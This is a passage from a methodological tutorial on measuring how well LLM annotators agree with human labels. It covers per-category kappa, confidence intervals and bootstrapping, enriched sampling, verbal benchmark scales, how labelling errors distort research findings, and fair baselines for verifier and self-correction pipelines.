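| Llama and Qwen | 24.7% | 0.000 | 96.2% | 0.000 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 79.0% | 0.480 | 96.2% | 0.375 |

The average kappa across all categories and pairs was 0.118, and Liu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that LLM annotators agree poorly, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. Llama labeled almost every answer "yes" for "manage" and "visit", which by itself brings kappa close to zero, and all the zeros in the table involve Llama. OLMo and Qwen agreed moderately, even on the rare "resource" category. The average therefore describes neither the model that could not do the task nor the two that partly could.

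OLMo and Qwen still disagreed enough to reverse a finding. The team wrote some of the patients' questions with plenty of detail and others with little. The vaguer questions led one chatbot to advise seeing a doctor more often according to OLMo's judgments and less often according to Qwen's, and both differences were statistically significant. The models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, so the size of the disagreement is weak evidence about today's best models.

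**Comments on computer code.** Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, tested whether an LLM could take over from one member of a team of annotators. The texts were 263 comments in which computer science students explained whether a piece of code had a security flaw. Four people had each labelled a quarter of them with nine yes-or-no codes. Each model then relabelled one person's share at a time, with the other three people's labels as examples. The comparison left out comments on which the annotator and a human reviewer had disagreed, which should have made the task easier. Kappa with the human labels, averaged over the four shares, was:

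| Code | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a variable or method | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mentions a line of code | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Uses relevant keywords | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Concerns the specific flaw | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Concerns security | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Mentions a possible attack | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
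| Finds no flaw | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Is unsure | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Is unclear | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Different models were weak in different categories. Mentioning a line of code was GPT-5's best category and DeepSeek's worst. One model's kappas by category are therefore a poor guide to another's, and a team that changes models should measure them again. Each person's share was only about 65 comments, so differences of 0.1 between neighbouring cells could easily be chance.

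Camporese and colleagues compare these figures with kappas of 0.93 to 0.98 between the human annotators and their reviewers. This comparison is unfair to the models because the reviewers were checking existing labels, and two people labeling independently would probably have agreed less. Some of the gap between models may also come from file handling. The team exchanged labels with the models as whole spreadsheets or lists through chat interfaces, and excluded several other models because they returned the wrong number of rows.

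**Identity claims by AI agents.** Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied Moltbook, a social platform on which AI agents post. They had Qwen3.5-397B label 1,706 posts and Claude Sonnet relabel 100 of them. Half of the 100 were posts that Qwen had classed as strong identity claims, compared with about 6% of posts in the full collection, so the kappas don't carry over to that collection. For 97 posts with labels from both models, the results were:

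| Does the post... | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| speak of AI agents as a group ("we agents")? | 85.6% | 0.715 |
| claim that agents share circumstances or a fate? | 84.5% | 0.695 |
| set agents apart from others, such as humans or AI companies? | 76.3% | 0.524 |
| say what agents are owed, threatened by or obliged to do? | 72.2% | 0.410 |

A post counts as a strong claim if it meets the first criterion and at least two of the others, and no exclusion applies. Kappa for this combined label was 0.373, lower than for any of its parts. When a category depends on several judgements, an error in any of them can make the final label wrong, so the category needs its own kappa even if each part has one.

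Cha and Kim also sorted strong claims into subtypes, which they could compare on only the 19 posts that both models considered strong. Kappa was 0.732 for claims about governance, 0.313 for status, 0.269 for threats and 0.128 for rights. They treat the rights results as the least reliable, which is sensible with so few posts. The published figures also imply that the same model applied the rights label in all ten posts where the two disagreed about it, because kappa could not otherwise be 0.128. The eight disagreements about threats must also have gone in one direction.

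The same pattern appears in the label for strong claims, which Claude applied to 19 of the 50 items Qwen had given it and to no others. The two models seem to have used different thresholds. A codebook that specifies how explicit a rights claim must be might remove much of this disagreement, but more examples of what rights are probably would not.

### Is explicit wording easier than implied meaning?

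Cha and Kim explain the drop from 0.715 to 0.410 by the kind of judgement each criterion requires. The first two criteria are mostly explicit in the text, while the last two require inferences about outsiders and norms that a post may only imply. If this explanation were generally true, a team could predict its weak categories from the codebook alone.

*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that LLMs annotate less reliably when a feature requires interpretation. It compares seven LLMs with expert labels for features of rituals in 567 passages from ethnographies. The best models reached F1 scores above 0.60 on the purpose of a ritual, such as a funeral or an initiation, and on actions such as dancing. On features that require interpretation, such as psychological discomfort or how aroused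 the participants were, scores stayed below 0.30. But the form of the question also mattered, since features with several possible levels had 90% lower odds of correct detection than yes-or-no features. Questions about arousal levels are harder both because they require interpretation and because they have several possible answers.

The security comments allow a more direct test, because all nine codes are yes-or-no questions. Three of them depend on words in the text (a variable name, a reference to a line, and keywords). If explicit wording made a code easier, these three should have the highest kappas. They average slightly higher than the other six for GPT-5 (0.29 against 0.24) and Claude (0.37 against 0.25), but lower for the two better models, DeepSeek (0.48 against 0.56) and Qwen (0.59 against 0.61).

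This apparent refutation depends on how the codes are sorted. Students who find no flaw or feel unsure often say so outright. If those two codes also count as explicit, kappa is about 0.1 higher for the explicit codes with all four models. Since reclassifying two of the nine codes reverses the result, this is a weak test of the explanation. Researchers who want to test it should classify their categories before seeing any kappas.

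Several individual errors involved explicit wording rather than a student's intentions. One of the codebook's examples for "line numbers mentioned" is a comment that begins "In this line" and contains no number, so the label is misleading. With one version of the prompt, GPT-5 marked every comment as naming a variable or method. Qwen sometimes mistook general technical terms such as "debug" for names in the source code.

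Obvious cues can make a category harder for a model to label correctly. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) asked six leading LLMs to search 50 news articles for nine kinds of passage that exploit readers' mental biases. One kind is quoting an expert, which counts only if the expert's standing takes the place of evidence. The models marked this category in 30 articles on average, compared with 19 in the human reference, and marked excessive negativity in 39, compared with 23. Most of the passages they marked for such categories contained the typical cue but did not meet the definition.

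Fettach and De Bie also show that a low category kappa between human annotators can have different causes. Their two annotators had a kappa of 0.23 on appeals to popularity. One had marked three articles and the other four, and the totals imply that they agreed on one, so there was little evidence either way. On negativity, where kappa was 0.47, one annotator had marked 24 articles and the other 11, which Fettach and De Bie attribute to a difference in threshold. The first problem calls for more cases and the second for a clearer rule, a difference that a list of kappas alone would hide.

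Vague categories are another possible cause, even when the subject is concrete. In the 14 political science tasks, Nakamura and colleagues had an alpha of 0.87 with one another on negative campaigning and 0.46 on moral rhetoric, both of which call for some interpretation. Alpha was 0.41 on gun control and 0.22 on the enforcement of smoking bans, although both topics have an obvious vocabulary. Such categories seem to be hard for LLMs too. Goodall and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between human kappa and the LLMs' F1 scores across six kinds of synchronised behaviour, although six is too few to establish a correlation of that size. Human kappa was 0.92 for singing together but 0.25 for "generic" movement together, which is also visible but has no clear boundary.

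LLMs can sometimes code implied meaning reliably too. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) cites evidence that a capable LLM can match human reliability in interpretive coding, but warns that a model may agree with people without measuring the concept they had in mind. Explicit wording probably helps on average, but a codebook's author can't use it to predict which categories will fail. A category's kappa may be low because a cue misleads the model, the annotators differ in strictness, the category's boundary is vague or there are too few cases. Checking each annotator's totals and about 20 of the mismatched texts will usually show which. The reference labels may also be at fault, as the blind review of educators' messages suggested for some codes.

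### What to report

An overall kappa is still worth reporting. When a team compares two prompts on a codebook with 20 categories, some kappas will rise and others fall by luck, and the team could claim success by citing only those that rose. Choosing the overall kappa in advance as the basis for comparison prevents this. It also uses every item in the sample, so it is usually more precise than the kappa for a rare category. Warrens defends it as a rough summary for readers who want a single figure, since it always lies between the lowest and highest category kappas. Those two values belong in the same sentence as the overall figure: "Overall kappa is 0.70, with category kappas from 0.23 for probing questions to 0.88 for praise."

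If the LLM's labels will be used for one category in particular, that category's kappa should be the main result and the overall kappa a supplement. The unweighted mean of the category kappas is worth adding only if the study treats the categories as equally important.

The table below gives the full results, with 95% confidence intervals from the standard large-sample formula. The intervals account for chance in which 1,000 messages were sampled.

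| Category | Reference | LLM | Both | Prevalence | Kappa (95% interval) | Main confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 600 | 630 | 540 | 60% | 0.68 (0.64–0.73) | LLM labelled 70 probing questions as explanations |
| Praise | 300 | 300 | 275 | 30% | 0.88 (0.85–0.91) | 20 swaps with explanation in each direction |
| Probing question | 100 | 70 | 25 | 10% | 0.23 (0.14–0.32) | LLM labelled 70 of the 100 as explanations |
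| All categories | 1,000 | 1,000 | 840 | – | 0.70 (0.65–0.74) | Explanation and probing question, 110 of 160 mismatches |

Readers can use the three counts in each row to recompute every kappa in the table, the share of cases found, and the share of labels that are right. The last column requires the full agreement table, which belongs in an appendix if the codebook is long. If items can have several labels, the bottom row should state how the summary weights the labels and how many items received no label from either annotator.

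## Sampling error and how to read a value

The 95% intervals in the tutoring results account for chance in which messages were sampled. The interval for probing questions is about twice as wide as that for the labels as a whole.

### The standard error

The standard error of a kappa is the typical distance between its value in a sample and its value in the whole collection. The simplest formula is Cohen's own, from 1960:

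SE = √(p_o(1 − p_o) / *N*) / (1 − p_e)

Here *N* is the number of items in the sample. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa. If a team drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the kappa for the whole collection. For the 1,000 tutoring messages:

- overall: SE = √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000) / 0.525 = 0.022, which gives 0.70 an interval of 0.65 to 0.74
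- probing questions: SE = √(0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000) / 0.156 = 0.066, which gives 0.23 an interval of 0.10 to 0.36

Raw agreement is uncertain by about one percentage point, both overall and for probing questions. Kappa divides by 1 − p_e, which roughly doubles this uncertainty overall but multiplies it by more than six for probing questions, where chance agreement (p_e) is 84%. With 200 messages and the same rates, the interval for probing questions would run from about −0.06 to 0.52, so the check could not distinguish an LLM that labels at random from one that does moderately well.

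Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt corrected this formula in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (1969). They explain that its assumptions are contradictory, since it holds the row and column totals fixed while letting the cells vary. They found that it generally gives too large a standard error. This happens with a rare category because an extra mismatch lowers raw agreement but also adds a "yes" from one annotator, which lowers chance agreement, so kappa falls by less than the simple formula assumes.

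The fuller formula needs the whole agreement table. Let p_ij be the share of items in row *i* and column *j*, r_i the total share in row *i*, and c_i the total share in column *i*. Then

variance = (A + B − C) / (*N*(1 − p_e)⁴)

- A = the sum, over the diagonal cells, of p_ii × [(1 − p_e) − (r_i + c_i)(1 − p_o)]²
- B = (1 − p_o)² × the sum, over all other cells, of p_ij × (c_i + r_j)²
- C = (p_o p_e − 2p_e + p_o)²

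and the standard error is the square root of the variance. For probing questions, A is 0.00392, B is 0.00170 and C is 0.00426. The standard error is then 0.048 instead of 0.066, and the interval is 0.14 to 0.32, as in the table of results. The simple formula is still handy for checking a published kappa, because it needs only p_o, p_e and *N*.

The fuller formula also shows how many messages each category needs:

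| Labels | Kappa | Interval with 1,000 messages | Interval with 200 messages | Messages needed for ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 0.70 | 0.65–0.74 | 0.60–0.79 | 170 |
| Explanation | 0.68 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.58–0.79 | 220 |
| Praise | 0.88 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.81–0.95 | 100 |
| Probing question | 0.23 | 0.14–0.32 | 0.02–0.44 | 880 |

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many messages. A team that planned its sample around the overall kappa would label about 170 messages and learn almost nothing about agreement on probing questions. The last column depends on kappa and prevalence, which are unknown beforehand, so planning has to start from a small pilot or a pessimistic guess.

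Megahed and colleagues offer a sample-size formula for LLM annotation, but it covers raw agreement, AC1 and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient (another name for the S coefficient), not kappa. Its inputs are the number of categories, the number of repeated runs, the margin of error and the confidence level, so it would give the same sample size for a label with 50% prevalence as for one with 1%. Sample-size guidance for kappa is available elsewhere, for example in *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005), an article on musculoskeletal research.

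### The bootstrap, and why to resample conversations

Both formulas assume a large sample of unrelated items. The bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation that treats the sample as a stand-in for the whole collection:

1. List the 1,000 messages, each with its reference label and its LLM label.
2. Draw 1,000 messages from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some messages will come up several times, and about 37% will not come up at all.
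3. Compute the overall kappa and every category kappa from the messages drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 5,000 values of each kappa.
5. Sort the values. Cutting off the lowest 125 and the highest 125 leaves the 95% interval.

If the messages come in conversations, step 2 should draw whole conversations. Messages in one conversation share a tutor, a student and a topic, so the LLM's errors tend to cluster. Suppose one tutor always asks for reasoning with "Walk me through it", and the LLM labels this as an explanation every time. Twenty such errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty, but drawing single messages treats them as independent and makes the interval too narrow. If the 1,000 messages came from 50 conversations, the program should draw 50 conversations with replacement and keep every message in each, including a conversation's messages twice if it is drawn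 twice.

A standard approximation from survey sampling multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of messages per conversation and ρ is the correlation between messages from the same conversation in their effect on kappa. With 20 messages per conversation and a ρ of only 0.1, the factor is 1.7. The interval for overall kappa then widens from 0.65–0.74 to 0.62–0.77, and the one for probing questions from 0.14–0.32 to 0.07–0.39. If the same tutors appear in many conversations, resampling tutors is safer. With only a dozen or so conversations, even this bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

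The bootstrap also can't supply cases that the sample lacks. Suppose 200 messages include three farewells and the LLM never uses that label. Kappa is 0 in every resample that contains a farewell, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, and the fuller formula also gives a standard error of 0. But the LLM's performance is not known that precisely, since missing all three farewells is compatible, at the 95% level, with finding up to 71% of farewells in general. The count of three is therefore more informative here than any interval for kappa.

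### Getting enough rare items

A random sample needs about 1,000 labelled messages to include 100 probing questions. An enriched sample needs fewer, but its mix of cases differs from the collection's, so the team has to reweight the results to match natural rates, as with the Apache emails.

Suppose a company has 100,000 tutoring messages. The LLM has labelled 7,000 of them as probing questions and 93,000 as something else, with the same error rates as before. The team draws 140 messages from the first group and 310 from the second, and annotators label all 450 without seeing the LLM's answers. Each message from the first group then stands for 7,000 / 140 = 50 messages in the collection, and each from the second for 93,000 / 310 = 300:

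| Who applied "probing question" | Messages in the sample | Weight | Estimate for the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| LLM only | 90 | 50 | 4,500 |
| Reference only | 25 | 300 | 7,500 |
| Neither | 285 | 300 | 85,500 |

Kappa is 0.32 from the raw counts and 0.23 from the weighted ones. Enrichment can also lower kappa. For the shop with 5% complaints, a sample drawn half from messages the LLM labeled as complaints and half from the rest would give about 0.32, compared with 0.43 in use, because false alarms make up a far larger share of the sample than of the shop's messages.

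The weighted estimate is precise as well as correct. Its 95% interval is about 0.15 to 0.32, slightly narrower than the one from 1,000 messages drawn at random, for less than half the labelling. (The two standard-error formulas don't apply to weighted counts. A bootstrap does, if it resamples each group separately and keeps the weights.)

Reweighting works only if every message had a known chance of selection above zero. Examples picked from memory have no known chance, so no weight can make them representative. A team that checks only the LLM's positive labels gives the other messages no chance of selection, so it can't estimate how many cases the LLM missed. The second group also needs a reasonable number of messages, because if the team had drawn only 20 from it, a single missed probing question would have counted as 4,650.

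### Should a report leave out rare categories?

Some researchers omit kappa for rare categories. Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, asked students at Boston University how they used AI, and had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash code the written answers. They had no human reference labels, so their Fleiss' kappas measure agreement between models, as they note. They give kappa only for codes with an average prevalence of at least 5%, because it is unstable for rarer ones, but report prevalence and raw agreement for every code. Counting a code once for each question and survey round, they report 95 kappas (median 0.88) and withhold 44.

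A fixed rule like this stops a team from dropping only the embarrassing values. It also protects readers who would remember a kappa but forget its interval. But the cut-off should use the number of cases rather than prevalence, because the number of cases determines how unstable kappa is. Each question in this study had 60 to 100 answers, so 5% means three to five answers. One of the printed kappas, 1.00 for students who liked the broader context in the classroom demonstrations, is based on three answers. In a study of 10,000 answers, the same rule would suppress the kappa for a code with 400 cases.

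Codes with a kappa just above 0.61 are hardly more stable than those below it. If two annotators each apply a code to 8 of 100 answers, and 4 of those answers are the same, kappa is 0.46, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The five printed kappas below 0.61 all belong to codes with a prevalence of 5–8%.

The withheld kappa values, which the table shows as dashes, also differ more than the printed raw agreement suggests. For answers about how students work with AI, the models had 97% agreement on a leftover code for other kinds of process. The rounded figures fit only one pattern, in which four answers each received the code from just one model, and kappa is then about −0.01. On the code for students who don't use AI and so have nothing to verify, agreement was 100%. All three models picked the same three answers, so kappa is 1.

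Reporting every category with its counts and interval would have shown this. Readers can already tell from a very wide interval not to rely on the value, and they can see why from the counts. A team that still wants a cut-off should set a minimum number of cases in advance, perhaps ten, and report only the counts for categories below it.

### Where the verbal labels come from

Researchers often translate kappa into a word such as "substantial". Most of these words come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which named ranges of kappa in order to discuss one example in consistent terms. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients into four classes by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients,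 with kappas of 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch call their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and claim only that they are useful benchmarks for this example.

McHugh proposed stricter names in 2012, with health research in mind:

| Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|
| Below 0: poor | – |
| 0.00–0.20: slight | 0.20 or less: none |
| 0.21–0.40: fair | 0.21–0.39: minimal |
| 0.41–0.60: moderate | 0.40–0.59: weak |
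| 0.61–0.80: substantial | 0.60–0.79: moderate |
| 0.81–1.00: almost perfect | 0.80–0.90: strong; above 0.90: almost perfect |

With the chance agreement in the tutoring data, a kappa of 0.61 would correspond to matching labels on about 80% of messages, not 61%. According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a statistical commentary on a screening test for lupus nephritis, McHugh objected to calling 61% agreement substantial when a 40% error rate would be serious in a clinical laboratory. It makes sense to consider the consequences of errors, but kappa is not percent agreement.

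*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 cut-off to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, where he observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be significant when reliability was below 0.8. Krippendorff used alpha, but computational linguists later applied the cut-off to kappa and treated values from 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable.

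Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time on a balanced category have a kappa of 0.64. Landis and Koch call this value "substantial", McHugh calls it "moderate", and those who follow Krippendorff place it below the tolerable range. The scales conflict because Landis and Koch's names ranges for a discussion, McHugh's reflects the consequences of clinical errors, and Krippendorff's concerns correlations. None of them allows for sampling error. With 200 messages, the interval for probing questions spans "slight", "fair" and "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

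Caban argues that the Landis and Koch scale has no special authority in AI evaluation and proposes minimum alphas that depend on the use: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for decisions about deployment or compliance. Linking the threshold to the stakes is an improvement, but it still relies on the assumption that errors of the same overall size do the same damage, which Reidsma and Carletta's simulation shows to be false.

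In one simulation, 3,000 items were generated with known labels, and errors were added to imitate a human coder. A neural network was trained on 2,000 of the items and tested on the rest. When the errors were random, they had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low kappas. The test scores understated its accuracy because some of the test labels were wrong. When the simulated coder instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and the test counted those errors as correct. The resulting scores were misleadingly high only below a kappa of about 0.55 if the real pattern in the data was very strong, but could be misleading even above 0.8 if it was weak.

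### What the labels are for

Whether a kappa is high enough depends on how labeling errors affect the planned analysis. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether experienced tutors ask more probing questions than new ones, and the true rates are 20% and 10% of messages. The LLM from the running example finds 25% of probing questions and wrongly applies the label to 5% of other messages, so it would label 9% of experienced tutors' messages and 7% of new tutors' messages as probing questions. The difference is in the right direction, but it is two percentage points instead of ten. Detecting it reliably would take about 2,900 messages per group, compared with about 200 using correct labels.

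Now suppose that experienced tutors phrase their questions more subtly, and the LLM finds only 10% of those questions. The measured rate would be 6% for experienced tutors and still 7% for new tutors, which reverses the finding. With enough messages, the reversed difference would be statistically significant. A category kappa computed from both groups together would not reveal this, so the researcher needs to check the error rates in each group separately.

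Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change research conclusions. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science studies and had 18 LLMs produce 13 million labels, using several reasonable prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of LLM labels, and counted the LLM's conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-label result in significance or direction.

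Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about 50%. These rates give equal weight to cases where the human labels showed a difference and cases where they didn't. When the human labels showed no difference, labels from GPT-4o, the best model, showed a significant one in 26% of cases. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Even when the direction was right, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40% on average.

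High agreement with the human labels gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues measured agreement with F1 rather than kappa. On one task, coding whether essays mentioned being a housewife, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. They also found no significant relation between how well people agreed with each other on a task and how often the LLMs' labels led to wrong conclusions.

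The exact rates probably don't apply to current models, since the study used GPT-4o and open models of the same period, and larger models did better. The rates also include errors where the results were nearly identical, such as a *p*-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with an LLM's. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but many occurred well away from it, and the reversals can't be dismissed as nearly identical results.

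A confidence interval for a single kappa does not include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, Baumann and colleagues could produce one by picking among the model and prompt combinations they had tried. They recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they test.

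They also compared ways of using a small set of human labels. Analysing 100 randomly chosen human labels alone gave false positives in about 10% of cases, compared with 30–38% for methods that used LLM labels without correction. This comparison favours the human labels, because they come from the same set that defined the right answer. Statistical corrections that combine both kinds of label also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. One of these, design-based supervised learning, uses the human labels to estimate and remove the LLM's bias. Like reweighting, it requires every text to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, so a random or properly weighted validation sample can also be used to correct the final analysis.

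Krippendorff, as quoted by Reidsma and Carletta, advises testing reliability for the "distinctions that matter" and experimenting with how unreliable data affect the conclusions. For the tutoring study, that could mean simulating the comparison between tutors with the error rates found in each group, and again with rates at the unfavourable ends of their intervals. A kappa that McHugh would call weak may be good enough if the difference between tutors remains, but even "substantial" agreement is not enough if the difference disappears or reverses.

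## Choosing the baseline for an added step

When an LLM's labels are too poor for the planned analysis, researchers often add a step in which a model reviews the labels and keeps or changes each one. This is self-verification if the annotating model does the review and cross-verification if another model does it. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025), a study of tutoring transcripts, writes each combination of models as verifier(annotator), so GPT(Gemini) means GPT checked Gemini's labels. It reports that verification improved kappa by 58%. Readers can't interpret a figure like this without knowing the baseline, which is the pipeline the team compared the new one to.

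### Measuring the change

Δκ is kappa with the added step minus kappa of a stated baseline. It isolates the effect of the step only if both pipelines use the same items, codebook and reference labels. Otherwise, a gain may come from an easier sample or a clearer codebook. If the added step is a verifier and people revise the reference labels after reading its arguments, the new labels will tend to be biased towards the verifier's answers.

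When a study tests the codebook itself, everything else has to stay fixed. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compares ways of revising a codebook. Every method started from the same initial codebook and used the same LLMs, and the team tested all the results on the same 4,032 utterances.

Suppose that a model now checks the labels of the 1,000 tutoring messages. The new agreement table is:

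| | After checking: explanation | After checking: praise | After checking: probing question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: explanation | 575 | 15 | 10 | 600 |
| Reference: praise | 12 | 285 | 3 | 300 |
| Reference: probing question | 83 | 5 | 12 | 100 |
| Total | 670 | 305 | 25 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement rises from 0.840 to 0.872. Chance agreement also rises, from 0.475 to 0.496, because the checked labels include more explanations, the largest category. Overall kappa is now (0.872 − 0.496) / (1 − 0.496) = 0.746. The results by category are less encouraging:

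| | κ before | κ after | Δκ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.68 | 0.74 | +0.06 |
| Praise | 0.88 | 0.92 | +0.04 |
| Probing question | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.60 | 0.61 | +0.01 |
| Overall | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |

With the check, 25 questions are labeled as probing, down from 70. The share of these labels that are right rises from 36% to 48%, but the number of real probing questions found falls from 25 to 12 out of 100. Someone studying probing questions would be better off without the check, although a team that looked only at overall kappa would adopt it.

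### What each baseline can show

The same checked labels can be compared with several baselines, and beating each of them supports a different claim:

| Baseline | What a positive Δκ supports |
|---|---|
| The same model's first pass | The checked labels agree with the reference better than the unchecked ones |
| A vote among independent passes, using at least as many calls | Checking is a better use of the extra calls than labelling again |
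| A first pass with an improved prompt | Checking adds something that clearer instructions would not |
| The verifier labelling alone | The verifier does better with the annotator's labels than without them |
| The best single model | The pipeline beats the simplest good alternative |

A pipeline of one annotation and one review takes two calls. A useful majority vote takes at least three, because two independent passes have no majority when they disagree. If a coin toss settles their disagreements, the result is on average no more accurate than a single pass.

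*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for comparing systems of several LLMs with a single one, proposes a rule that doesn't require the baseline and the pipeline to use exactly the same resources. A gain can be credited to the interaction between models only if the baseline uses at least as many resources as the pipeline, but a baseline that uses no more resources is enough to rule a gain out. If checking beats a three-pass vote, the extra call can't explain the gain. If the three-pass vote wins, the comparison is inconclusive. Tokens matter as well as calls, since a review prompt usually repeats the codebook and the message and adds the annotator's reasons. The votes also need a temperature above zero, or the passes will be nearly identical.

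**A better prompt.** The clearest evidence on annotation comes from Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* They built seven datasets with detailed guidelines and five human labels per item, and counted a model's label as correct if at least two of the five people had chosen it. Their basic pipeline has three LLM annotators and a verifier that compares their reasons. They tested it against a single annotator with three kinds of prompt:

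| Prompt | Single annotator | Three annotators and a verifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 59.9% | 65.4% | +5.5 |
| With similar labelled examples | 67.6% | 68.3% | +0.7 |
| Automatically optimised | 69.8% | 70.2% | +0.5 |

With the plain prompt, the pipeline's advantage over a single annotator seems large enough to justify its extra calls, but most of that advantage disappears when both use a better prompt. A single annotator with an optimised prompt beats the plain pipeline by more than four points. Even asking the single annotator to reason before answering brings its score to 64.1%.

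Pipelines can still gain from better design. Ke and colleagues also developed a version that learns decision rules from past errors and tunes each agent's prompt separately. It reached 74.7% with the same arrangement of annotators and verifier. The main results don't include a single annotator with those learned rules, so they don't show how much of this gain depends on using four agents.

The kappas differ much less than the accuracies, ranging from 0.57 for the plain single annotator to 0.62 for the best pipeline. Each is a Fleiss' kappa computed with the model as a sixth annotator alongside five people, so 10 of the 15 pairs of annotators are pairs of people, whose agreement no pipeline can change.

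One baseline for an added verifier is the verifier working alone. Suppose the annotator has a kappa of 0.30 and the pair reaches 0.45, a 50% improvement. If the verifier would reach 0.50 by labelling the messages itself, a researcher would get better labels by using only the verifier.

This can happen if the verifier accepts some labels that it would not have chosen. If both models use each category equally often, and the verifier accepts the other model's label in a random quarter of their disagreements, the pair's kappa is ¾ × 0.50 + ¼ × 0.30 = 0.45. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's suggestions influenced the people who saw them in a similar way.

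Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics and Sudoku, in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that a verifier from another model family tends to help more than self-verification. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the accuracy of the model that produced them. The baseline is therefore the first model, so a large gain doesn't show that the pair is more accurate than the verifier alone. They also found that stronger models make better verifiers for other families, as one would expect if a strong verifier can often solve the problem itself.

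One possible baseline is the best single model available, which may not be part of the pipeline. If it is, it matters which steps it performs. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) tested a pipeline for programming tasks in which a cheap model planned the work and reviewed the final code. The pipeline solved 8.1 percentage points fewer tasks than a single call to the strong model and cost 1.27 times as much. The study can't separate the effect of the cheap model's planning from that of its review.

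*Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) more sensibly uses its best annotator as the adjudicator. With that design, the same model working alone is an essential baseline. A team should pick the best single model on development data, because the highest of several scores on the test sample is partly due to luck.

### The earlier debate about self-correction

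These problems first appeared in research on LLMs that correct their own answers. Several papers had reported large gains before *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced those gains to three faults in the comparisons.

Some studies used the correct answers to decide which responses the model should revise. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to choose which responses to revise without the correct answers, its accuracy fell to 75.1%. On a test of common sense, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the correct answers and fell to 38.1% without them.

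Sending only the mismatched messages to the verifier would be the same mistake in annotation. In the tutoring data, a verifier that ignored the messages and replaced each of the 160 mismatched labels with one of the other two labels at random would fix about 80 of them, raising raw agreement from 84% to about 92%.

Other studies had given self-correction more model calls than the baseline. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which three copies of a model debate their answers. Two rounds of debate took nine responses and reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a single response. A majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

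The remaining fault was a poor first prompt. In one task, the model had to write a text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. Self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt stated the requirement clearly, the model included 81.8% before any correction, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

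In their survey of this research, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers had been mixing up three questions: whether a model can improve its best possible first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result beats other methods. Answering the first two requires a strong prompt for the initial answer, while answering the third requires strong baselines that use a similar amount of compute. They conclude that no study had shown prompted self-correction to work on general tasks under fair conditions.

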